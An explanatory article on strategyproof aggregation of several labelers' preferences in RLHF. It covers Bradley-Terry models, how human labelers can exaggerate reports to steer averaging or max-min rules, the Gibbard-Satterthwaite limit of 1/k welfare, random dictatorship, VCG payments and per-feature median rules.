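# Strategyproof aggregation of labeler preferences in reinforcement learning

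## Several labelers, one policy, and the incentive to misreport

Strategyproof aggregation of labeler preferences is the problem of training one AI system on the judgements of several people, called labelers, so that none of them gains by answering falsely. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to what people want. Labelers disagree, but the developer has to release a single system, and a labeler who knows how the developer will combine the answers may benefit from giving a false one.

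RLHF uses comparisons instead of scores because, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, a reader cannot attach a meaningful number to a paragraph of text but can reliably pick the better of two. The developer shows a labeler two responses to the same prompt, records the choice, and repeats this over many prompts. The developer uses these records to estimate a reward function, a formula that gives every response a number and tends to give preferred responses the higher one. The developer then adjusts the system until its responses earn high reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

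In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pool all the labelers' answers and estimate one reward function. Rawat objects that the resulting score depends on who did the labeling, which pairs they saw and how the developer fitted the model, so it is not a neutral human preference. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead estimate a separate reward function for each of *k* labelers from that person's own *n* comparisons, then combine the estimates into one policy.

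### One decision or many

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. The environment draws a context *s* (for a language model, a prompt) from a fixed distribution $\rho$, the policy picks an action *a* (the response), and the episode ends without affecting the next. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this setting because the labelers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, ranked responses on the current prompt alone.

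In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions affect later states. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon *H* (the number of steps in an episode), an initial state distribution $\rho$, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. Labelers here compare two trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, that begin in the same state. When *H* = 1, there are no transitions, and the MDP is a contextual bandit with context distribution $\rho$.

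In both settings, the learner chooses a policy from a set $\Pi$, called the policy class. For example, an assistant might answer health questions, three quarters of them routine and one quarter urgent. For each kind of question, it decides whether to explain in full or in one line, and whether to advise seeing a doctor. That makes four possible answers to each kind, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 deterministic policies, which can serve as $\Pi$.

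### Rewards, feature expectations and welfare

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward. Each pair of state and action has a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and labeler *i* has a reward parameter $\theta_i$, a vector of weights on those features. The labeler's reward is the weighted sum $\theta_i \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For the health assistant, suppose the first feature is 1 for a full explanation and 0 for one line, and the second is 1 if the answer advises seeing a doctor and 0 otherwise. Labeler 1, with $\theta_1 = (2, -1)$, values explanations and mildly dislikes the advice. For this labeler, a full explanation is worth 2 − 1 = 1 with the advice and 2 without it.

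The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. In a language model, the features usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, according to Zhu and colleagues. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a richer feature map can represent utilities that are nonlinear in the raw attributes of an outcome. The assumption fails when the map omits something that a labeler cares about, because no $\theta$ then describes that labeler.

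A policy's feature expectation is the vector of average feature values that it produces:

$$z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\,[\phi(s, \pi(s))].$$

Suppose the assistant explains everything in full and advises a doctor only when the question is urgent. Then $z_\pi = \tfrac{3}{4}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1,1) = (1, 0.25)$. A labeler's utility from the policy is $\theta \cdot z_\pi$, which for the labeler above is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Even if the policy is a network with billions of parameters, these two numbers are enough to calculate its utility to anyone whose reward depends on these two features. Wojtowicz and colleagues base their whole analysis on the same kind of vector, measured relative to choosing at random.

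In an MDP, the average is taken over the *H* steps as well as over starting states. Suppose a user who receives the advice leaves at once, so the missing turn has features (0, 0), while a user who does not receive it asks one more question. Over two turns, explaining and advising immediately gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). Explaining first, then explaining and advising, gives (1, 0.5). Both policies give the same amount of advice, but the first gives half as much explanation because of its effect on the next state.

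Social welfare is the average of the labelers' true utilities. With $\theta_i^*$ for the true parameter of labeler *i*,

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i^* \cdot z_\pi .$$

The table applies this to three labelers and to three policies that all explain in full.

| | Reward parameter | Advise when urgent, z = (1, 0.25) | Always advise, z = (1, 1) | Never advise, z = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
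| Labeler 1 | (2, −1) | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Labeler 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Social welfare | | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Constant advice is best for the group but gives labeler 1 half of what the last policy would. Labeler 1 therefore has an incentive to lie. If the learner averages the reports, labeler 1 can succeed by reporting a weight of −4 on advice instead of −1, because this makes the average weight negative.

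The case for adding up utilities goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite his theorem that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is. The theorem does not provide a common unit for measuring those utilities. In the table, labeler 3 has more influence on the question of advice than labeler 2 because labeler 3's utility is 2 and labeler 2's is 1, which is fair only if the numbers measure the same thing in both people.

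### Reading the size of a preference from noise

In RLHF the units come from the labelers' inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the standard assumption about how people answer comparisons, sets the probability that a labeler with parameter $\theta$ prefers action $a_0$ to action $a_1$ at

$$\mathbb{P}_\theta(a_0 \succ a_1 \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a_0)}}{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a_0)} + e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a_1)}} = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot [\phi(s,a_0) - \phi(s,a_1)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

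For trajectories, the sums of the features along the two sequences replace $\phi(s,a_0)$ and $\phi(s,a_1)$. When the two rewards are equal, the labeler chooses each option with probability 1/2. As the gap grows, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 1.

Suppose labeler 1 compares two full explanations that differ only in whether they include advice. The reward gap is 1, so labeler 1 picks the version without advice about 73 times in 100. A labeler with a weight of −4 on advice would pick it about 98 times in 100. Both prefer the version without advice, so their choices differ only in how often they pick the other one.

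According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if every reward gap shrinks by half, a labeler who used to get a pair right 90 per cent of the time gets it right only 75 per cent of the time. Doubling $\theta$ squares the odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and doubling it again gives 81 to 1. To exaggerate every weight by the same factor, a labeler therefore never has to favour the answer they like less. They only have to leave out some of the contrary answers that a preference of their true strength would produce. Exaggerating a single weight takes more than that. To pose as (2, −4), labeler 1 would also have to reject a full explanation with advice in favour of a one-line answer without it, against their real preference, in roughly 88 of 100 such pairs.

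A single answer doesn't show how strong a labeler's preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. Standard RLHF has to infer strength from patterns across comparisons. The linear model makes this feasible because it treats two pairs with the same difference in features as repetitions of one question, even when the texts have nothing else in common.

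A labeler whose choices are noisy can also exaggerate a preference by picking their favourite answer more often, which is impossible for someone who already picks it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues study pooled RLHF in a model where the deployed system chooses at random between two answers. As their labelers approach perfect consistency, training becomes a vote count on each question, and misreporting stops benefiting them, provided the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

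### What counts as a lie

Write $D_i(\theta)$ for the data that labeler *i* produces by answering according to $\theta$, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's data, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the algorithm returns. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if, for every labeler *i*, every true parameter $\theta_i^*$, every false parameter $\tilde\theta_i$ and any $D_{-i}$ whatever,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_i^* \cdot z_{\hat\pi(D_i(\tilde\theta_i),\,D_{-i})}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\theta_i^* \cdot z_{\hat\pi(D_i(\theta_i^*),\,D_{-i})}\big] + \varepsilon .$$

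It is strategyproof if this holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. Both sides of the inequality use the labeler's true parameter, because lying changes the policy but not the labeler's preferences. The inequality covers any data from the other labelers, so a labeler doesn't need to guess what they will do. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is in units of utility. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, labeler 1 in the table, who gets 1 from the policy that is best for the group, could get at most 1.1 by lying.

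Under this definition, a labeler lies by choosing a false parameter $\tilde\theta_i$ and drawing every answer from the BTL model with $\tilde\theta_i$ in place of $\theta_i^*$. The definition excludes flipping chosen answers one by one. This restriction keeps the statistics usable. When answers come from a BTL model, the estimate converges to the parameter that generated them at a known rate as *n* grows, so the estimate from a liar's answers converges to $\tilde\theta_i$. Handpicked labels have no such parameter for the estimate to approach. The restriction therefore reduces a problem about thousands of labels to a problem about one reported vector per person.

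This narrows the problem less than it seems to, because maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the recorded answers most probable, reduces any set of answers to one fitted vector. Someone who flips labels individually still submits a vector, though with finer control over its value. Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and let people submit $\theta$ itself. This removes sampling error, so $\varepsilon = 0$ throughout their analysis.

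If the definition treats the noise in a labeler's answers as part of their preference, a truthful labeler must contradict themselves at exactly the rate that $\theta_i^*$ implies, and one who takes more care counts as misreporting. Taking more care is also hard to distinguish from having stronger preferences when the model includes a temperature $\tau$ that divides every reward gap. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling the weights and the temperature by the same factor changes no choice probability, so the data cannot separate larger weights from less noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) multiplies the reward gap by such a factor to simulate annotation quality, from random answers at zero to perfect ones at infinity. A labeler with $\theta = (2, -1)$ at half the usual temperature has the same choice probabilities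 as one with $\theta = (4, -2)$ at the usual temperature, or one with $\theta = (2, -1)$ who exaggerates twofold at that temperature.

The BTL model above fixes the temperature at 1 for every labeler, so it attributes the whole difference to preference. Shen and colleagues remove the ambiguity differently, by requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. That suits their purpose of fitting a separate model to each user, but it would not be neutral in a calculation of social welfare, because it assumes that every labeler cares the same amount in total.

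Inconsistent answers may also have nothing to do with preference strength. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and across framings of a question, and giving less weight to those who score badly. It treats answers that change over time as a sign that the person may have no real attitude on the question. The BTL model gives such a person a $\theta$ near zero, the same as someone who has thought about the question and cares little about it.

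### Strategic labelers and adversaries

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats strategic feedback and data poisoning under one heading, but they call for different defences. A strategic labeler has a true parameter $\theta_i^*$ and chooses their report to maximize $\theta_i^* \cdot z$. Any harm to others is a side effect, and the labeler has no reason to lie if lying doesn't increase this value. The designer can therefore look for a rule under which honest reporting is each labeler's best strategy, and that guarantee holds even if all *k* labelers are strategic. An adversary corrupts some fraction of the data to spoil the result. No rule makes an adversary honest, so the defence has to limit the damage, which it can do only while the corrupted fraction stays small. The strategic labeler in this setting also controls less than a poisoner might, because the developer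 fixes the pairs in advance and the labeler chooses only the answers.

It is unclear how common strategic labelers are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* asserts that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but does not measure how many do. Rawat lists inattention and ideological motives alongside strategy. A contractor who is paid per comparison and will never use the system has little to gain from working out the rule, while patients who label answers for a health service they rely on have much more to gain.

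Strategyproofness does not protect against labelers with harmful preferences. In this model, an adversary who wants to lower everyone's welfare is a labeler whose true parameter points opposite to the group's average. A strategyproof algorithm gives that labeler no reason to misreport that parameter, and it counts the report like any other.

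## How one labeler can steer current methods, and what perfect strategyproofness costs

No published study appears to have measured whether RLHF labelers distort their answers to gain influence over a model. The expectation that some would do so is based on theory and on experiments with people in comparable positions.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and had 657 people use it in two five-minute sessions. Every participant heard random songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described adjusting their behavior in similar ways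 on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it. The experiment shows that people fit their signals to what they believe about the learning rule, but it doesn't show that they would misreport at someone else's expense, because participants' choices affected only their own recommendations.

Labelers train a system for other people as well as themselves, as did the participants in a series of experiments on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other, the responder, either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Those responders changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit. Treiman,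 Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had already found that participants would give up earnings to teach an AI fairness, even if they would never encounter that AI.

It is less clear that the participants were calculating. According to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool thinks the participants may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The new behaviour also outlasted the training, which suggests habit. In a follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more.

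*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) comes closest to testing aggregation rules. Groups of five divided a budget among three public projects, and the experimenters assigned each subject a preferred division. When the outcome was the average of the proposals, subjects voted for extremes more often if the best exaggeration was easy to work out than if it was hard. Subjects voted truthfully more often under a median rule that rescaled the result to fit the budget, but many misreported even when they would have done just as well by voting truthfully.

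People do exaggerate under averaging when they can see how. This is harder for most labelers, who know neither the aggregation rule nor one another's answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accepts that such ignorance can weaken the incentive to exaggerate, but compares relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found a different problem, systematic inconsistency, in two RLHF datasets from real labelers. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Exaggeration, by contrast, makes a labeler's answers more consistent, so filters for careless labeling would tend to miss it. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and treat a user who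 often prefers the stronger model as attentive. A user who exaggerates a taste for something the stronger model does more often would score as unusually attentive.

### Exaggerating to outweigh the others

Any method that averages labelers' reports gives them an incentive to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 3 would make the average 5, so the rater has a reason to report a lower score. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in pooled RLHF with noisy labelers, the deployed system's feature vector is a weighted average of the vectors that each labeler's reports would produce alone. A labeler who reports a more intense preference moves their own vector and therefore the average.

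Labelers can also gain by ranking a rival answer lower than they think it deserves. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. This voting rule gives an answer one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose two labelers rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Answer A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third labeler moves A to last place, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

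Methods that keep each labeler's reward function separate have the same weakness. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues, maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example to show that it is not strategyproof. The example has two labelers, two actions and enough data to estimate every report exactly. Labeler 1 has $\theta_1^* = (1,0)$ and labeler 2 has $\theta_2^* = (0,1)$. Action *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and action *b* has features (3/4, 0).

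| | True utility of labeler 1 | True utility of labeler 2 | Reported total, both honest | Reported total if labeler 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Action *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both labelers report honestly, the learner picks *a*. If labeler 1 claims to dislike the second feature, to which they are actually indifferent, *a* loses half its reported total and the learner picks *b*. Labeler 1's welfare then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

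Labeler 1 can also exaggerate a real preference instead of inventing a dislike. Reporting (3, 0), which triples the preference, raises the reported total of *b* to 9/4 and that of *a* only to 2. Any factor above 2 is enough. Either lie changes labeler 1's answers only slightly. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, labeler 1 picks *b* over *a* about 56 times in 100 when honest and about 68 times when lying, which is enough to outweigh labeler 2, who honestly picks *a* about 62 times in 100.

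### Appearing worse off

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler instead of the average. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example for this method, the actions and labeler 1 stay the same, but labeler 2 now has $\theta_2^* = (1/2, 1/2)$. Action *a* is worth 1/2 to both labelers. Action *b* is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2. The worst-off labeler gets 1/2 from *a* and 3/8 from *b*, so the learner picks *a*. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), *a* appears to be worth 0 to labeler 1, while the worst-off labeler still gets 3/8 from *b*, so the learner switches to *b*.

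Labeler 1 can also manipulate this method, but by understating a preference rather than exaggerating it. Tripling a preference gains labeler 1 nothing here, because it makes them look better off, and this method gives weight to whoever looks worst off. If labeler 1 reports (1/2, 0), *a* appears to be worth 1/4 to them and *b* appears to be worth 3/8 to each labeler, so the learner picks *b*. A labeler can produce that report by answering closer to random, which would look like carelessness.

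The lie lowers the worst-off labeler's utility from 1/2 to 3/8, which the method is meant to prevent, but raises average welfare from 1/2 to 9/16. Manipulation defeats the developer's chosen objective, but it doesn't always lower average welfare.

### Exaggerating on a feature that nobody values

Misreporting might not matter much if the resulting policy were always nearly as good. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out for Pessimistic Social Welfare with an example in which one labeler destroys almost all the welfare. Let *B* be the greatest length that a reward parameter can have, *L* the greatest length of a feature vector, and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. There are three features:

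$$\theta_1^* = (0,1,0), \qquad \theta_i^* = \left(\tfrac{B}{k-1},0,0\right)\ \text{for every other labeler},$$

$$\phi(a) = \left(\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2},\,0,\,0\right), \qquad \phi(b) = \left(0,\,\varepsilon,\,\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Everyone except labeler 1 values only the first feature, and *a* has a lot of it. Labeler 1 values only the second, and *b* has a very small amount of it. Nobody values the third, which might be a greeting at the start of the answer, but *b* has a lot of it. If everyone reports honestly, the learner picks *a*. Labeler 1 then reports (0, 0, *B*), a strong preference for greetings. The other labelers have no preference about greetings, so their reports don't counteract this one.

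With 11 labelers, *B* = 10, *L* = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the ten other labelers each put weight 1 on the first feature, so *a* is worth 9.999 in total. After the lie, *b* appears to be worth 9.9995, and the learner switches to *b*. The true total falls from 9.999 to 0.01, all of which goes to labeler 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the loss is at least $BL - 3\varepsilon$ and conclude that the learned policy can be almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof sums the labelers' utilities, but their definition of social welfare averages them. Under that definition, welfare in the numerical example falls from 0.909 to 0.0009. Averaging doesn't change the proportion lost, but it reduces the amount to about *BL*/*k*, which shrinks as the number of labelers *k* grows.

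This holds beyond the example. If the learner limits every report to length *B*, one labeler can move the average report by at most 2*B*/*k*. The feature expectations of any two policies are at most 2*L* apart. With exact estimates, one liar can therefore lower average welfare by at most 4*BL*/*k*. In the example, the lie destroys nearly all the welfare because the other labelers' preferences are so weak that one labeler reporting at full strength can match all of them combined. If each of them had a weight of 10 instead of 1, labeler 1 could not change the outcome.

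### Why no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k

A developer might respond by requiring an algorithm under which no labeler can ever gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every such algorithm sometimes loses at least (*k* − 1)/*k* in average welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The theorem covers voting rules that accept any ranking of the alternatives from each voter and name one winner. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter can ever gain from a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

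To apply this to RLHF, the proof turns every election into a training problem:

1. There is one state, and each of the *m* alternatives becomes an action.
2. Each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all the others (a one-hot vector). A labeler's weight on a feature is then simply their reward for one action, so any ranking is possible.
3. Each voter becomes a labeler who gives their first choice a reward of 1, their second 1 − $\delta$, and their *j*-th, from the third onwards, $\delta(m-j)$, where $\delta$ is tiny. With four actions and $\delta$ = 0.01, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.
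4. The winner of the election is whatever action the algorithm picks.

If the algorithm is strategyproof, so is this voting rule. The rule must then be a dictatorship or have at most two alternatives that can ever win, and both kinds of rule can produce very bad outcomes.

Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator in a group of ten with four actions. Labeler 1 ranks $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while the other nine rank $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The algorithm picks $a_1$, which is worth 1 to labeler 1 and nothing to anyone else, so average welfare is 0.1. Action $a_2$ would have given 0.999. As $\delta$ shrinks, the loss approaches 9/10. Now suppose instead that the algorithm always picks one of the same two actions, and all ten labelers rank those two third and fourth. Average welfare is then at most 0.01, when it could have been 1. The argument for this second case needs at least four actions,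 although the proof states the condition as at least four labelers.

In 1978 Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this result to mean that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed alternatives. In their hard case, each labeler has a private favourite worth 1, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise, worth 1 − $\delta$. A dictatorship picks one labeler's favourite, which gives an average value of about 1/*k*, while the compromise would give nearly 1. The two-alternative rules don't help, because if there are many possible compromises, at least one is almost never chosen.

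That description of strategyproof lotteries is too narrow. A learner could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between that person's two favourite actions. Nobody can gain by naming a different pair, yet this rule is neither a dictatorship nor a choice between two fixed alternatives. In the hard case it picks the compromise half the time and loses only about half the welfare. The theorem's conclusion still holds for this rule, but showing it takes a different case, in which each labeler has two private favourites and the compromise is everyone's third choice, worth almost as much. The rule then never picks the compromise, and average welfare is back to about 1/*k*. If the rule chose among more favourites, the same argument would work with the compromise ranked just below them.

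Kleine Buening and colleagues also express the result as a ratio. With *k* labelers, a strategyproof algorithm can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, or a tenth with ten labelers.

### Choosing one labeler at random

When rewards are never negative, a very simple rule reaches this limit. The learner draws one labeler at random and adopts that person's best policy, a rule known as random dictatorship. A labeler whom the learner draws gets their favourite policy by being honest, and the reports of the others have no effect. Write $\pi_i$ for labeler *i*'s favourite policy and $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest welfare. Then

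$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W(\pi_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\theta_i^*\cdot z_{\pi_i}}{k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\theta_i^*\cdot z_{\pi^*}}{k} \;=\; \frac{W(\pi^*)}{k}.$$

The first inequality holds if no utility is negative, because keeping only the utility of the labeler the learner drew then cannot raise the total. The second holds because labeler *i* likes $\pi_i$ at least as much as $\pi^*$.

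Random dictatorship usually does much better than its worst-case guarantee, which for three labelers is 33 per cent of the best possible average welfare. For example, the three health-assistant policies that explain everything in full differ only in when they advise seeing a doctor. Among these, labeler 1 would choose the policy that never advises it, which gives average welfare of 0.67, and labelers 2 and 3 would choose the one that always does, which gives 1.33. Picking a labeler at random therefore gives 1.11 on average, or 83 per cent of the best possible.

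This guarantee does not hold with negative rewards. Suppose each of two labelers has a favourite worth 1 to themselves and −1 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to both. Choosing one of the two favourites at random gives average welfare of 0, while the compromise gives 0.9.

The argument also assumes that the learner knows each reported parameter exactly. With finite data, even a rule that uses only one labeler's answers can reward lying. Suppose that labeler prefers one action to another by 0.25, and the learner asks for one comparison and takes whichever action the labeler picks. A labeler who answers at the honest noise level gets the preferred action 56 per cent of the time. A labeler who answers as if the preference were overwhelming gets it almost every time and gains about 0.11. This lie harms nobody, because no other labeler is involved and it only removes noise that the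 definition of honesty requires.

### Ways round the theorem

The impossibility result applies only when there are at least three alternatives and labelers might rank them in any order. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, so in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, perfectly consistent labelers gain nothing by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict the problem by assuming that the learner can set each feature independently of the others.

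A developer can also accept a method that lets labelers gain a little by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes one for a system that answers at random, and measures each group's utility by the probability that the system gives the group's favourite answer. The method isn't strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain in equilibrium. A group does best to rank its true favourite first, even if it misreports the rest of its ranking. The limit on gains applies only in equilibrium, so it is weaker than $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, which limits the gain whatever the other labelers report.

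Auction designers who use neural networks usually measure how much a bidder could gain by lying instead of proving a limit on that gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how they search for each bidder's most profitable lie during training and penalise the network for the gain, which they call regret. The search can miss the best lie, so a network may look safe in training and still fail against a bidder who finds a lie the search missed.

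### Charging labelers for their influence

The theorem applies to algorithms that can only choose a policy. If the developer can also charge or pay labelers, it can make lying unprofitable while the learner still picks the policy with the highest welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite payment schemes by Sun and colleagues for fine-tuning with several reward models, by Park and colleagues for RLHF with heterogeneous feedback, and by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, who apply theirs to online advertising. Such schemes often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory.

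In its basic form, VCG picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest reported total and charges each labeler for the harm that their report does to everyone else:

$$p_i \;=\; \max_{\pi}\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde\theta_j\cdot z_\pi \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\tilde\theta_j\cdot z_{\hat\pi}.$$

The first term is the highest total utility the others could have had without labeler *i*, and the second is the total they get now, both according to their reports. After the charge, labeler *i* has their own true utility plus the others' reported utilities, minus the first term, which labeler *i* cannot affect. Labeler *i* therefore wants the learner to maximise the sum of their true utility and the others' reported utilities, and the learner does this if labeler *i* reports honestly.

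In the example with $\theta_1^* = (1,0)$ and $\theta_2^* = (0,1)$, the learner picks *a* if both labelers report honestly. Labeler 2 alone would also have chosen *a*, so labeler 1 pays nothing and gets a net value of 1/2. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), the learner picks *b* and labeler 2 loses 1/2. Labeler 1 must then pay 1/2 for an action worth 3/4, which leaves a net value of 1/4. In the greetings example, labeler 1 would have to pay 9.999 for a gain of 0.01.

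VCG is hard to implement, first because the developer needs an exchange rate between reward and money. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model measures rewards relative to the noise in a labeler's answers, and choosing between two texts doesn't reveal how much the labeler would pay for the better one. If labeler 1 values a unit of reward at more than twice the rate the developer charges, the lie becomes profitable again.

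The scheme also charges labelers who answer honestly. In the same example, labeler 1 would have got 3/4 from *b* if labeler 2 had not taken part, but gets 1/2 from *a*, so labeler 2 owes the difference of 1/4 despite telling the truth. The developer can cover these charges by paying a large enough flat wage, which doesn't change anyone's incentives as long as it does not depend on the labeler's own answers.

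Computation is another obstacle. Calculating each labeler's charge requires finding the best policy without that labeler, so a group of 100 needs up to 101 optimised policies. The proof of strategyproofness assumes that each policy is exactly optimal for the reports, which no one can guarantee for a language model.

VCG also doesn't stop labelers from lying together. Suppose two labelers each prefer *b* by 1/4 and two others each prefer *a* by 1/2. If everyone reports honestly, *a* wins. If the first two both report a preference of 2 for *b*, then *b* wins by 4 to 1. It would still win by 2 to 1 if either of them were removed, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays anything. This is consistent with strategyproofness, which only rules out gains from lying alone.

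Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because payments are often impractical. Hao and Duan use weights instead of money, gradually giving more influence to labelers who prove accurate.

Companies already pay annotators for good work, which encourages effort but doesn't necessarily prevent strategic labeling. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a company that can check only *n* of an annotator's answers and pays a bonus if the estimate from those answers passes a statistical test. In its experiments, selected test items called golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks. But where labelers legitimately disagree, there is no correct answer to check against, and strategic labelers who recognise the golden questions can answer those honestly and skew their answers to the rest.

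### Training on corrupted data

Corruption-robust training defends against adversaries rather than strategic labelers. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues let an adversary alter both the trajectory features and the labels in a fraction of the samples, while Bukharin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues consider adversaries who only flip labels.

Such training limits the damage but does not remove the incentive to lie. In the first two-labeler example, labeler 1's false report lowers average welfare by 1/8 and raises labeler 1's own utility by 1/4. A training method could therefore guarantee a welfare loss of no more than 1/8 and still leave labeler 1 better off lying. The false data would also be hard to identify, because a labeler who really had the parameter (1, −1) would give the same answers. Discarding unusual answers would exclude honest labelers with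 minority preferences as well as liars.

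## The median taken feature by feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the average of the labelers' reports with a median taken separately for each feature. The rule is easiest to analyse when the learner knows every reported parameter exactly and can set each feature independently, so that the achievable feature expectations fill a box such as $[-1,1]^d$. Under these two assumptions, honest reporting is exactly optimal for every labeler, rather than optimal to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

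### Averages and medians of a single number

Suppose three labelers have to set the typical length of an answer, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 450 words. The average is 250. The labeler who wants 200 can report 50 instead, which brings the average down to 200. The labeler who wants 450 can then report 600, which brings it back to 250.

The median of the honest reports is 200. The labeler who wants 450 gains nothing by reporting 1,000, because 200 is still the middle value. Reporting 150 would lower the median to 150, which is further from what they want. Similarly, the labeler who wants 100 can't lower the median by misreporting, and would raise it by reporting more than 200. The third labeler already has their ideal length.

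This argument requires only that preferences are single-peaked. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines this to mean that each voter has one favourite value and, of two values on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. The result therefore holds even if a labeler dislikes long answers much more than short ones.

For such preferences, medians are nearly the only option. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only each voter's favourite value. Any such rule that is strategyproof and treats all voters alike takes the median of the reported values and some fixed extra values, known as phantom votes. With three labelers and two phantom votes at 300 words, the result is 300 unless all three labelers report lengths above 300 or all three report lengths below it. With both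 phantom votes at the minimum length, the result is the shortest length that anyone reports. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, so they also cover a system that offers only a few fixed lengths.

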